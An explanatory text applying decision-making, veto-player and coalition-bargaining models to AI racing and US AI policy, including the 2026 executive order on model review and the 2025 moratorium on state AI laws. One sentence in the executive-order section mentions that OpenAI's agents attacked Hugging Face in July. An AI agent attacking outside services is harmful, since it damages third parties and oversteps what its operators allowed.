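Bendor and Hammond argue that Allison's rational actor was too simple to test single-player explanations fairly. Allison mostly looked for the one goal that best explained the Soviet decision, although a rational actor can pursue several goals at once. His actor also makes only one choice and faces no uncertainty, so the model leaves out factors such as the long-term value of a reputation for firmness.

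The model also lacks an opponent who responds. Allison described rational choice as picking the option with the best consequences, but in a crisis the consequences depend on what the other side does. Bendor and Hammond illustrate this with a game in which the United States inspects Cuba closely or casually while the Soviet Union decides whether to install missiles. The United States wants to inspect closely only if the missiles are coming, and the Soviet Union wants to install them only if inspection is casual. Whatever pair of actions they choose, one side would want to switch, so in equilibrium each side acts unpredictably.

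In their example, the United States gets 1 from inspecting closely when there are missiles and −1 when there are none. Casual inspection gives it −1 when there are missiles and 2 when there are none. The two kinds of inspection are equally good for the United States when the chance of missiles is 60%, so in equilibrium the Soviet Union installs them 60% of the time. A single rational actor would therefore send missiles in some crises and hold back in others, which an observer might mistake for a new faction taking over.

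A modeller who explains a state's behaviour by its factions should therefore compare the result with a good single-player model, one that includes uncertainty, time and a rival who responds.

### Simple rules and complicated behaviour

Allison based his organisational process model on the work of Herbert Simon, James March and Richard Cyert, who studied how people with limited attention make decisions. He concluded that organisations which follow simple rules behave simply, so the best forecast for next year is a slight variation on this year. Bendor and Hammond show that the conclusion doesn't follow. They don't claim that real agencies use the rules in their counterexamples, only that simple rules can have complicated results:

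- A rule may respond to varied inputs. "Tit for tat" means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, so the behaviour it produces is as varied as the other player's.
- A rule may feed on its own results. Suppose a developer spends a share x of its budget on safety and sets next year's share at 3.7x(1 − x). Starting from 40%, the share goes to 89%, 37%, 86% and 44%, and it never settles down, although nothing about the rule is random.
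- A rule may involve learning from experience. Suppose one safety test works 80% of the time and another 60%. Engineers who lean towards a test after it works and away from it after it fails, at the same rate, will still use the worse test a third of the time in the long run.
- A few rules may combine in many ways. Chess has six kinds of piece and more possible games than anyone could ever play.
- One rule may generate others. A defence ministry that always spends 10% of its budget on research will keep acquiring new weapons, each with its own procedures.
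- An organisation may have so many rules that outsiders cannot tell which it will apply, as with judges choosing among precedents.

To predict what a developer will do, the modeller therefore has to write down the rules it follows and work out their consequences, rather than just assume that it follows routines.

Bendor and Hammond also reject the idea that organisations simply inherit their members' mental limits. An organisation can divide a problem among specialists and work on all the parts at once. It can also duplicate effort, as the US Navy did when several teams independently developed a key component of the Polaris missile. If five teams each have an independent 30% chance of finishing on time, the chance that at least one does is 83%. Duplication helps when only one team needs to succeed, but does harm when a single failure is enough to cause the bad outcome, as with the ten laboratories.

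They trace Allison's pessimism about routines to his standard of comparison. Simon compared organisations with individuals of limited ability and saw routines as a help. Allison's book starts from a perfectly rational actor, and any routine looks like an obstacle by comparison. A model of one imperfectly rational actor, in cells 2a and 2b, would have shown how much of the trouble came from human limits and how much from organisation.

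### Bargaining under a president

The governmental politics model has the opposite problem from the rational actor model, because it includes so much, from personalities and working styles to old obligations, that Bendor and Hammond call it "an analytical kitchen sink". Its best-known proposition is that where you stand depends on where you sit, meaning that officials argue for their department's interests. But in the missile crisis, the secretary of defense was more dovish than many of his officers. Because Allison also lets values and personality influence officials, it isn't clear whether this counts against his model.

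They suggest a model with far fewer variables, such as authority, expertise and outside political support. They also want modellers to separate conflicts over goals from conflicts over beliefs. Suppose two ministers both have C = 30, but one thinks each racer adds a 5% risk of catastrophe and the other thinks it adds 15%. Their race gains are +3 and −1, so they favour opposite policies even though they have the same goals. Evidence about the risk could settle their disagreement. It would help less if they agreed on the risk but had C = 10 and C = 90, because they would then have to bargain or outvote each other.

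Krasner doubts that there is much bargaining to model. A president can appoint like-minded department heads, dismiss them, influence their budgets and decide whose advice to hear, so their preferences depend partly on the president's. Bureaucracies set policy on their own only when the president is not paying attention, and he thinks a president's attention reflects the president's own values. He also worries that the bureaucratic account gives leaders an excuse for their failures.

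Bendor and Hammond accept much of this, but they identify two sources of power that a president does not control. Subordinates may have allies outside the executive branch, for example in Congress, who can make trouble for the president. They may also know things that the president doesn't, though they would probably use that advantage quietly, since open bargaining would alert the president. Both sources are limited, because a president can choose which allies to work with when outside opinion is divided, and can catch up with the experts by studying an issue closely. Bendor and Hammond cite a 1975 study by Wilfrid Kohl, which found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear view of it.

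Krasner also concedes that Allison is more convincing about how officials carry out decisions. Kennedy followed the blockade closely and ordered the Navy to move it from 800 to 500 miles out, but Allison's evidence suggests that the Navy did not do so promptly. This matters for AI because a pause would depend on years of compliance inside laboratories.

Hoyt (2000), in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process*, addresses the dispute by setting three conditions for using a bargaining model: a group makes the decision, no member can settle it alone, and the members disagree. He argues that the Cuban missile crisis was a poor test of the model because Kennedy could settle the matter himself.

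### How a hierarchy filters the options

A hierarchy determines who compares which options, so even a president with the final say chooses only among those that reach the top. Hammond began to model this formally in 1986 by treating an organisation chart as a kind of voting agenda.

Suppose a president with C = 30 has a hawkish deputy with C = 10 and a dovish deputy with C = 90. They are considering four programmes, with prizes and risks invented for this example. Each official values a programme at its expected prize minus C times its risk.

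| Programme | Expected prize | Risk | Hawkish deputy | President | Dovish deputy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full race | 8 | 20% | 6.0 | 2.0 | −10.0 |
| Race with safety tests | 7 | 12% | 5.8 | 3.4 | −3.8 |
| Slow programme | 5 | 6% | 4.4 | 3.2 | −0.4 |
| Pause | 3 | 2% | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Each deputy compares two programmes and sends the better one to the president, who chooses between the two that arrive.

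| Hawkish deputy compares | Dovish deputy compares | President sees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full race, tested race | Slow programme, pause | Full race, pause | Pause |
| Full race, pause | Tested race, slow programme | Full race, slow programme | Slow programme |
| Tested race, slow programme | Full race, pause | Tested race, pause | Tested race |

The same three people with the same preferences choose three different policies, and the president gets the one he prefers among the three only under the last arrangement. Hammond and Paul Thomas argued in *The Impossibility of a Neutral Hierarchy* (1989) that organisational structures generally favour some outcomes over others. This partly supports Krasner. A president who designs the structure has a lot of power, but to use it well he has to know what his deputies are leaving out.

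The result also depends on whether the deputies anticipate the president's choice. Under the first arrangement, a hawkish deputy who knew the president's ranking would foresee that the full race would lose to the pause. He would send up the tested race instead, and it would win.

### Organisations with no clear process

Some organisations seem too disorderly for any of these models. In 1972 Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen proposed the "garbage can" model for organisations with unclear goals and members who come and go. In this model, problems, solutions and people move independently of one another, and decisions depend on which of them happen to coincide. For example, a scandal that breaks in the week of a board meeting might lead a developer to adopt a safety tool that had sat unused for years.

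Jonathan Bendor, Terry Moe and Kenneth Shotts criticised this work in *Recycling the Garbage Can* (2001). They argued that the written theory was too vague to build on, and they reran the accompanying computer simulation. The simulated decision-makers moved in lockstep from one decision to the next, whereas the theory describes disorder. The simulation therefore did not represent the theory and could not support it. They recommended starting again. Olsen replied that their proposed repairs were alien to the spirit of the original work. A modeller can still use the idea that timing matters, but has to specify who attends to which problem and who has the authority to act.

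### Coding the 2026 executive order

On 21 May 2026, hours before the signing ceremony, President Trump called off an executive order asking AI developers to let the government review their most powerful models before release. On 2 June he signed a version that cut the review period from 90 days to 30 (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Signs Downsized AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

The accounts of what happened rely heavily on unnamed officials. The Wall Street Journal's account appeared in the Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, and The Daily Beast summarised Politico's. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) drew on Semafor and Axios.

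| Person or company | Reported position | Power over the order |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Wanted nothing to endanger the American lead over China | Could sign, change or drop it |
| David Sacks, former White House AI adviser | Opposed the draft, then backed the shorter review | Advice |
| Susie Wiles, chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, Treasury secretary | More scrutiny (Journal) or a middle position (Politico) | Advice |
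| Pete Hegseth, defense secretary, and Emil Michael, his under secretary | More caution; Hegseth thought the plan too weak | Advice |
| Sean Cairncross, national cyber director | More scrutiny (Journal) or a compromise (Politico) | Advice |
| Ryan Baasch, National Economic Council | Shorter, voluntary review | Advice |
| Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg | Opposed a 90-day review | Advice; could withhold their companies' models |
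| OpenAI | Supported the original draft | Advice; could withhold its models |

A label in such reports can mean something different from the same label in a model. One official called Hegseth and Michael "AI hawks" because they fear what the technology could do in the wrong hands. In the baseline game, a hawk is an actor who gains from racing, and that fear alone doesn't make them hawks in this sense. Nor does the label settle their views on related disputes such as chip exports.

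The list of decision-makers changed once Trump signed the executive order. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the Treasury and two security agencies must design the review, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers. Other officials, including the president's science adviser, are only consulted. Developers can choose whether to take part. Both the draft and the final text ruled out mandatory licensing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

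The episode can defensibly be coded as cell 1b, with Trump as a single decision-maker who lacks information. Only he could sign, so the episode fails Hoyt's second condition for a bargaining model. According to Tech Times, the callers argued that even a voluntary 90-day review would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones. Suppose a 90-day review is worth 6 to Trump and a 30-day review is worth 4, before he subtracts the loss from delay.

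| Trump's estimate of the cost of each month's delay | 90-day review | 30-day review | No order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

If he believes the lower estimate, he signs the 90-day order. If the calls persuade him of the higher one, he cancels it and later signs the 30-day order. The model explains this sequence without bargaining or a change of goals.

The other coding puts the episode in cell 5b, where several decision-makers have conflicting goals. The president needed developers to cooperate with a voluntary scheme, which gave executives the kind of outside power that Bendor and Hammond describe. Tech Times reports that security officials wanted a 90-day review and industry executives wanted about two weeks. If the result was a weighted average of 90 and 14 days, the security officials' weight was about 21% for a 30-day review.

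This second model also depends on where the modeller places Wiles and Bessent. Politico's sources put them between Sacks and Hegseth, so a voluntary review looks like a compromise among three camps. The Journal puts them on the side of more scrutiny, which leaves Sacks with few allies among the senior officials named. The modeller then has to explain why Sacks's side won so much, perhaps by giving extra weight to people who could call the president directly.

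The two models differ on what would change the policy. In the single-president model, a credible finding that reviews cause little delay would bring back the 90-day version, even if Sacks and the executives still objected. In the bargaining model, that finding would matter much less than a change in who had access to Trump or whose cooperation he needed.

Later events fit the bargaining model slightly better. The Hindustan Times article describes growing alarm among officials after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Trump still declined to set up an industry-funded regulator after Musk, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told him of their concerns. But a president deciding alone could have made the same choice if he cared enough about staying ahead of China.

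## Finding who can block a change of policy

The two models of the 2026 executive order differ on whether only Trump could have stopped it by refusing, or the developers could have too. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) built a general theory of who can block a change of policy. He defined a veto player as an individual or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo, and used the idea to compare how easily different political systems can change policy.

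### The procedure

1. List everyone whose consent the change requires.
2. Place the policy each of them likes best on a scale, along with the status quo.
3. Find the win set, which contains every proposal that all the veto players prefer to the status quo.
4. Drop any player whose removal would leave the win set unchanged. This is the absorption rule.

Listing the veto players requires knowing how decisions are made in practice. Tsebelis counts legislative chambers and presidents that can actually block a change, along with the parties in a governing coalition. He leaves out Britain's House of Lords because it can only delay laws. Courts, armies, interest groups and committee chairs may be veto players on particular issues, and in some countries wage policy needs the agreement of both workers' and employers' representatives. In an AI developer, a board that must approve each release is a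 veto player, but a safety team that only gives advice is not.

The modeller also has to ask what happens if nobody agrees. Tsebelis notes that "default solution" would be a more accurate term than "status quo". If a law imposing a pause expires after a year, the default after that is racing, and a hawk can end the pause just by refusing to renew the law.

Suppose a state sets the permitted pace of AI development on a scale where 0 means no development and higher numbers mean faster development. A safety ministry prefers a pace of 2, a legislature prefers 5 and a commerce ministry prefers 9. These numbers are invented, like those in the baseline game. Each body wants the policy as close as possible to its ideal, and all three must consent to a change.

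If the current pace is 7, the commerce ministry blocks any reduction and the other two block any increase. Every pace from 2 to 9 is deadlocked in the same way. If the current pace is 12, all three want to slow down. The commerce ministry accepts any pace between 6 and 12, because those are closer to 9 than 12 is. The other two accept everything in that range, so that range is the win set.

| Veto players' ideals | Paces that cannot change | Win set if the current pace is 12 |
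|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 only | 0 to 12 |
| 2, 5, 9 | 2 to 9 | 6 to 12 |
| 2, 5, 6, 9 | 2 to 9 | 6 to 12 |
| 2, 5, 9, 11 | 2 to 11 | 10 to 12 |

A new player at 6 makes no difference because it always accepts a change that the players at 2 and 9 both accept. Adding a defence ministry at 11 shrinks the win set to between 10 and 12. On a single scale, only the two most extreme players matter. Tsebelis's 1995 paper applied the absorption rule only to players with identical positions, but his later work extended it to any player located between the others.

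The win set limits the outcome but does not determine it. If the current pace is 12, a commerce ministry that could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer would propose 9, while a safety ministry with that power would propose a pace just above 6. Deadlock also gives officials more freedom, because an agency that could set the pace itself could choose anything from 2 to 9 and the veto players would never agree to overrule it.

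Vetoes can also stop the cycles that majority voting allows. The factions that voted on pace and chip controls moved away from their starting policy of 50 and 40, and all three ended up worse off. If each had a veto, that policy would stay in place, because it lies inside the triangle formed by their ideal policies, and any change would move it further from at least one faction's ideal. This assumes that the factions care equally about both issues and cannot compensate one another. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, points out that even many veto players could easily agree if they cared about different issues. A faction that cared mainly about pace could give way on chip controls in return for faster development.

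### Why racing and restraint can both last

When a state requires unanimity to change its policy, each faction is a veto player, so the existing policy stays in place if the factions disagree. In the baseline, the two hawkish factions block a unilateral pause and the dovish faction blocks racing. The C = 30 faction never blocks a change on its own, since it favours any change that both of the others favour.

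The vetoes also make the state slower to respond to evidence. In the table, q is again the risk that each racer adds.

| Decision rule | A racing state pauses if q is | A pausing state races if q is |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Above 12.5% | Below 12.5% |
| Unanimity | Above 25% | Below 5% |

If new evidence raised the estimated risk from 10% to 20%, a state ruled by majority would stop racing, but one that required unanimity would continue because the C = 10 faction would still gain 1 from racing. If that second state had already been pausing, however, a drop in the estimated risk from 10% to 6% would not restart the race.

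Veto players make both racing policies and safety commitments harder to change once they are in force. Tsebelis takes no general position on whether such stability is good, because that depends on whether the existing policy is good. When only one person's consent is required, policy can change as soon as that person changes their mind, as happened with the 2026 executive order if Trump decided alone.

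A promise to pause is more believable if breaking it requires the doves' consent. All three factions would rather have both states pause than both race, so they would all accept a reliable agreement to pause. Once it was in place, the hawks would want to race alone, but the C = 90 faction would block them because racing alone gives it 0 instead of 5. A rival that knew about this veto would have less reason to fear a breakout, provided it could trust the laboratories to obey.

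A veto protects a policy only while the veto itself survives. In *Equilibrium Veto Players*, Ganghof and Eppner (2016) studied 21 advanced democracies from 1955 to 2015 and argued that politicians are more likely to weaken or abolish veto institutions that constrain them heavily. A government that cannot repeal a safety law might therefore try to remove the institution blocking the repeal.

### Evidence from legislation

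Tsebelis tested the theory in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999). He counted 75 significant laws on working time and conditions that 15 Western European countries introduced between 1981 and 1991. As he had predicted, governments whose parties stood further apart ideologically produced fewer of these laws. The effect was statistically significant but small. According to Ganghof, the most divided government produced on average about one law fewer than a single-party government. The effect would not be statistically significant without four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of the four stayed in office for a very long time, so they had more time to pass laws.

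Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) used a much larger sample in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*. Their coders read more than 1,000 country reports and recorded about 5,600 reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy in 13 countries over 20 years. They estimated each party's position from its election manifestos. Greater ideological distance between coalition parties reliably reduced the number of reforms only in minimal winning cabinets, which are coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left. It had no reliable effect across all types of government taken together.

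This pattern fits the theory. A minimal winning cabinet needs the votes of all its parties, and no others, to pass a law. A larger coalition can pass a law without one of its members, while a minority government needs votes from outside. When Tsebelis analysed each type of government separately, his results were also statistically significant only for minimal winning cabinets. The theory therefore has the most support where it is clearest who can block a change. These studies cover domestic economic and social policy, so applying their results to AI or military policy requires assuming that similar bargaining takes place there.

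### Identifying vetoes and preferences independently

Ganghof's main criticism is that researchers can nearly always construct a veto-player explanation after the fact if they are free to choose the players and their preferences. His example is Giuliano Bonoli's study of British pension reform. Britain's powerful government should have been able to pass its original plan, but it made concessions. Bonoli then divided the government into separate players, which preserved the veto explanation. Ganghof suggests that the government may simply have revised its beliefs about the downsides of reform.

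The tax cuts that followed the American reform of 1986 raise a similar problem. Left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand made large cuts even though they generally did not favour lower taxes on the rich. Tsebelis argued that governments with few internal divisions could adapt quickly. Ganghof replied that this does not explain why left-wing parties wanted the cuts, and that finance ministers had probably changed their minds about what high tax rates would achieve. Australia's Senate could also have blocked the cuts.

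If the C = 30 faction in the baseline game stops objecting to a pause, the policy change alone does not show whether the faction lost its veto or raised its estimate of the risk. Raising the estimate from 10% to 13% is enough to change its race gain from +1 to −0.2.

Ganghof also questions whether parties accept every proposal that improves on the status quo. An opposition party may block an improvement if it would lose votes by helping the government. In the pace example, the safety ministry's ideal of 2 is 10 points from the status quo of 12. Suppose an opposition party with the same ideal holds the veto instead, and accepts only policies within 6 points of that ideal. The win set, which ran from 6 to 12, now runs from 6 to 8. The party would reject a cut to 9 even though it wants slower development.

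Tsebelis defends his simpler way of counting veto players by arguing that ignoring a coalition partner hurts a government politically, even when it does not need that partner's votes. Minority governments usually sit near the political centre and control which proposals reach parliament, so they can often pass the policies they want. However, Angelova and colleagues' study found weak results for oversized and minority governments, which supports his critics on this point.

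König, Luig and colleagues (2010) tried to improve the measurement of preferences in *Measuring Policy Positions of Veto Players in Parliamentary Democracies*, objecting that many studies treat party positions as fixed across time and context. The manifestos that Angelova and colleagues used can change from one election to the next. A party's position on a left–right scale may be a poor guide to its view of a particular law, but because parties write manifestos before the reforms they are used to predict, using them reduces the risk of circular reasoning. An analyst of AI policy could take the same precaution by identifying the veto players from statutes and company charters, and their preferences from earlier statements, before looking at the outcome.

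### AI workers as veto players

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied the theory to military AI in the United States and identified AI employees, their managers and the government as veto players. At the time, few prominent American AI organisations researched lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and kill targets by themselves, for the US government. The government and some managers wanted more collaboration, but many employees refused.

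Google was the leading example. In March 2018 its involvement in Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, became public. In April about 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing it, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield suggested that managers and officials had thought they were playing a two-player game. He attributed much of the employees' power to the shortage of skilled researchers, who could easily find other jobs. He thought the situation was "broadly likely to continue", but was unsure whether the workforce would stay united and whether the supply of researchers would catch up with demand.

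His expectation did not hold up well for military work. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 workers after protests against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. That July the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These contracts show that leading developers had become much more willing to work with the military, though the contracts did not specifically concern autonomous weapons.

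Employees still had power in other disputes. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within days. The employees used their power to reverse a decision by the board, so powerful employees do not necessarily make a developer more cautious.

Belfield may have modelled a damaging protest as a veto. Google's managers did not formally need their employees' consent, but they had to consider the harm from resignations and bad publicity. Suppose managers with C = 10 gain 3 from racing. A walkout that reduces their payoff by 4 stops the race, but one that reduces it by 2 does not, so employees can lose their blocking power even if the rules stay the same. Ganghof's problem arises here too, because employees may also have become more willing to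 do military work. Deciding between these explanations would require evidence about employees' views as well as their bargaining power.

### Consensus without real agreement

Even someone who can veto a change may choose not to. Van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, model groups in which a proposal passes unless somebody vetoes it. Each member can support the proposal, stand aside or veto it. Supporting or vetoing means taking a public position, which in itself leaves the member worse off. A veto may also harm the member in other ways, including by forfeiting whatever the member gains from the group reaching a decision and by damaging future cooperation.

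The next table uses the values from one of their illustrations. Taking a public position lowers a member's payoff by 0.5, a veto lowers it by another 0.25, and the passage of any decision raises every member's payoff by 0.5. Blocking therefore changes a member's immediate payoff by −h − 1.25 compared with standing aside, where h is how much the member favours the proposal. The table also includes an assumed loss of 0.5 from reduced future cooperation after a veto.

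| How much the member favours the proposal (h) | Immediate gain from blocking | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.25 | Supports it |
| 0.3 | −1.55 | Stands aside, although in favour |
| −1 | −0.25 | Stands aside, although opposed |
| −1.5 | 0.25 | Stands aside to protect future cooperation |
| −2 | 0.75 | Vetoes it |

The first four members alone would pass the proposal with one supporter and two opponents, and the official record would show a consensus. The fifth member, if added, would block it. The member least willing to let a proposal pass limits what the group can adopt, however many others oppose it.

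This changes the unanimity result in the baseline game. Suppose a racing state considers a pause just after an accident, when public anger means any faction that vetoes it would lose 4. The hawks would lose only 3 and 1 from the pause, so they don't veto it. Once the anger fades they want to race again, but now the doves can block them. Similarly, a scare about a rival could start a race if the doves would briefly lose more than 5 by vetoing it, and the hawks could then keep the race going after the scare had passed.

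Van Elteren and Kleshnina also examine whether the threat of losing future cooperation is believable. Two members take turns making proposals, and each proposal takes from the other member as much as it gives the proposer. Vetoing lowers a member's payoff by 0.5, and next round's payoffs count for 80% of this round's. If a veto would end all meaningful cooperation, a member will accept a demand of up to 0.9, because its own turn to propose comes next. But after a veto, the next proposer would do better to propose 0.5, which the other member would accept, than to carry out the punishment. The threat is therefore not believable unless the rules restrict which proposals members can make or penalize departing from the punishment.

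They compare the model with records of 366 working papers submitted since 1991 in the Antarctic Treaty System, where any state with decision-making rights can block a measure. Members adopted 80% of proposals to revise existing arrangements at the meeting where they first appeared, but only 38% of proposals for new ones. Members postponed proposals for new arrangements, or agreed to them without adopting a formal measure, more often than they recorded a disagreement. In 2025, for example, they adopted a revised plan for one emperor penguin colony while still disagreeing about special protection for the species. Proposals for new arrangements may have involved larger changes than revisions did, so the gap does not directly measure how much the consensus rule slows change.

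## Modelling coalition bargaining over AI law and inside organisations

Veto analysis usually leaves a range of policies that could pass, and the choice within that range depends on who writes the proposal. Under majority rule, the proposer also decides whose support to seek and whom to leave out. Bargaining models predict these choices and what the proposer must offer each supporter.

### Dividing a fixed sum

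David Baron and John Ferejohn published the standard model of coalition bargaining in 1989. Suppose three division heads at an AI developer have to divide next year's computing power, which counts as one unit.

1. A lottery gives each head an equal chance of becoming the proposer.
2. The proposer names a share for each of the three.
3. They vote at once, with no amendments, and two votes are enough. This is a closed rule.
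4. If the proposal fails, they hold a new lottery, but the delay makes any given share worth only 90% as much. The 0.9 is the discount factor, written δ.

The three heads are in identical positions and will eventually divide the whole unit, so each expects 1/3 before any lottery. After a rejection, the next lottery is one round away, so that expectation is worth 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 today. A head therefore accepts any offer of 0.3 or more. The proposer needs only one other vote, and so gives one colleague 0.3, gives the other nothing and keeps 0.7. These shares are consistent with the initial expectation, because equal chances of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 average 1/3.

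With n members and q votes needed, each partner gets δ/n and the proposer keeps 1 − (q − 1)δ/n. The table uses δ = 0.9.

| Members | Votes needed | Proposer keeps | Each partner gets | Members left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 101 | 51 | 0.55 | 0.009 | 50 |

This solution assumes that members ignore what happened in earlier rounds. In the lecture notes *Models of Elections*, Squintani shows that without this assumption, any division can be an equilibrium among five members with a discount factor above 0.875. The members only need to threaten that whoever proposes a different division will get nothing in the next round.

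The proposer's payoff also depends on the amendment rule. Under an open rule, another member, chosen at random, can either put the proposal to a vote or offer a rival version. In Squintani's solution for three members, a proposer with δ = 0.9 offers 0.36 to one partner, who puts the proposal to a vote if chosen. Half the time the excluded member is chosen instead and replaces the proposal. The proposer's expected payoff is therefore 0.40, compared with 0.70 under a closed rule. When δ is below about 0.73, delay reduces payoffs so much that the proposer offers both colleagues enough to win their support and avoid the risk of an amendment.

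### Proposers in the laboratory

Baranski and Morton (2020), in *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining*, pooled data from experiments in which people divided real money under these rules. The table shows the average share that proposers asked for in the first round, after five games of practice.

| Members | δ | Could they talk first? | Predicted share | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
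| 3 | 0.5 | No | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.9 | No | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1 | No | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.8 | No | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Proposers asked for much less than the model predicts, and the cost of delay had no significant effect on their demands. The model predicted coalition size better. About 62% of proposals gave a meaningful share to exactly as many members as the vote required, and 85% of proposals passed in the first round. The working paper finds little support for the theory's predicted shares, while the published version, *The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2021), describes the outcomes as qualitatively in line with the theory. A modeller could reasonably rely on the model for the size of a coalition but not for the shares its members receive.

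Resentment may explain part of the gap. After a rejection, players retaliated against the failed proposer and anyone who had voted for the proposal. A proposer who expects this has good reason to ask for less.

*Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (Agranov, 2020) surveys what happens when members can talk before the proposal. Under majority rule, they mostly talk in private and compete for a place in the coalition by offering to accept less, which raises the proposer's share. Under unanimity, they mostly talk in public about fairness, and the splits become more equal. In an experiment that separated veto power from proposal power, veto power was the greater advantage. Players in these experiments divided small sums, so ministers with careers at stake may behave differently.

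### Making an offer against a default

An AI law applies to everyone in a state, unlike computing power, which can be split between divisions. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, provided the standard model for this case. In their model, one agenda setter makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal for a policy on a single scale, and the existing policy continues if the proposal fails.

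Suppose the commerce ministry, whose ideal pace is 9, is the setter and needs one more vote, from either the legislature (5) or the safety ministry (2). The commerce ministry has to concede less to win over the legislature, which accepts any pace at least as close to 5 as the current one.

| Current pace | Paces the legislature accepts | New pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 to 8 | 8 |
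| 4 | 4 to 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 3 to 7 | 7 (no change) |
| 12 | 0 to 12 | 9 |

The further the current policy is from what the legislature wants, the more the setter can get. If safety campaigners cut the current pace from 4 to 0 while the commerce ministry kept control of the agenda, the final pace would be 9 instead of 6.

A setter who can make further proposals is even stronger. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) considers a setter who makes every proposal, where each one that passes becomes the new default. It proves that when the problem is dividing a fixed sum, the setter gets its favourite outcome if it has at least n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, where n is the number of voters and q is the number of votes needed to pass a proposal. If 60 of 100 votes are needed, three rounds are enough. Rotating the right to propose moderates policy. In a model by Baron that Squintani describes,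 three members have ideal policies along a line, and a lottery picks who proposes in each round. The members at the two ends propose compromises, because an extreme policy would give the other end a default to exploit in the next round. The right to draft AI policy is therefore worth much more to an office that holds it for years than to one that holds it once.

### Sixty votes and two-thirds

Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* applied this logic to the US Congress. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so the decisive vote is rarely the one that completes a simple majority.

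In a simple model, senators are numbered from 1, who wants the slowest AI development, to 100, who wants the fastest, and each senator's number is also their ideal pace. The president wants very fast development. A bill to speed up development needs senators 41 to 100, so senator 41 can block it. The president would veto a bill to slow development down, and overriding the veto takes senators 1 to 67, so senator 67 can block that bill. Any policy between 41 and 67 therefore stays in place. Krehbiel calls this range the gridlock interval.

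If the current pace is 60, nothing passes, although most senators want a slower one. If it is 80, senator 67 accepts any pace down to 54, so the median senator, at about 50, has to settle for 54. If it is 95, the median senator can get 50. Krehbiel concludes that gridlock is normal even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and that successful bills usually have large bipartisan majorities. The filibuster half of the model explains little about the period before the 1970s, when senators rarely used delay in this way.

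### How large a coalition should be

By contrast, William Riker had argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that people form coalitions just large enough to win, because every unnecessary member takes a share of the winnings. This size principle applies when one side's gain is the other's loss, members can compensate each other, and everyone knows how everyone else will vote.

AI law often violates all three conditions. A rule that prevents a catastrophe benefits even the people who voted against it, so the coalition loses nothing by including them. Leaders who are unsure how many votes they have also have reason to recruit a few extra.

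Tim Groseclose and James Snyder identified another reason in 1996: a larger coalition can be cheaper. Suppose a lobbyist wants to win over a committee of three indifferent members, and a rival will then spend up to 6 to reverse the result. If the lobbyist pays two members, the rival needs to win back only one, so each must receive 6, or 12 in total. If the lobbyist pays all three, the rival needs to win back two, so 3 each is enough, or 9 in total.

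### The moratorium on state AI laws

These models come from research on budgets and ordinary legislation, and no established equivalent exists for AI law. Some formal work on AI regulation leaves out the legislature. For example, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* models what a single social planner would choose. Applying bargaining models to AI laws therefore means informally comparing the models with the public record.

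In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. House leaders allowed hardly any amendments, so members had to accept or reject the whole bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill if she had.

A budget bill of this kind needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but senators can offer any number of amendments. On 1 July they voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The rest of the bill passed the same day by 51 to 50, with the vice-president breaking the tie.

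The bargaining models predict this difference between the chambers. A closed rule lets leaders pass an unpopular provision inside a popular package, while an open rule exposes it to a separate vote. The comparison isn't a clean test, since the two chambers also have different members. The bill's 51 votes match Riker's principle exactly. A few objectors mattered so much because three Republicans already opposed the whole bill, and one more could have defeated it. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) describes Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, as instrumental in the moratorium's defeat.

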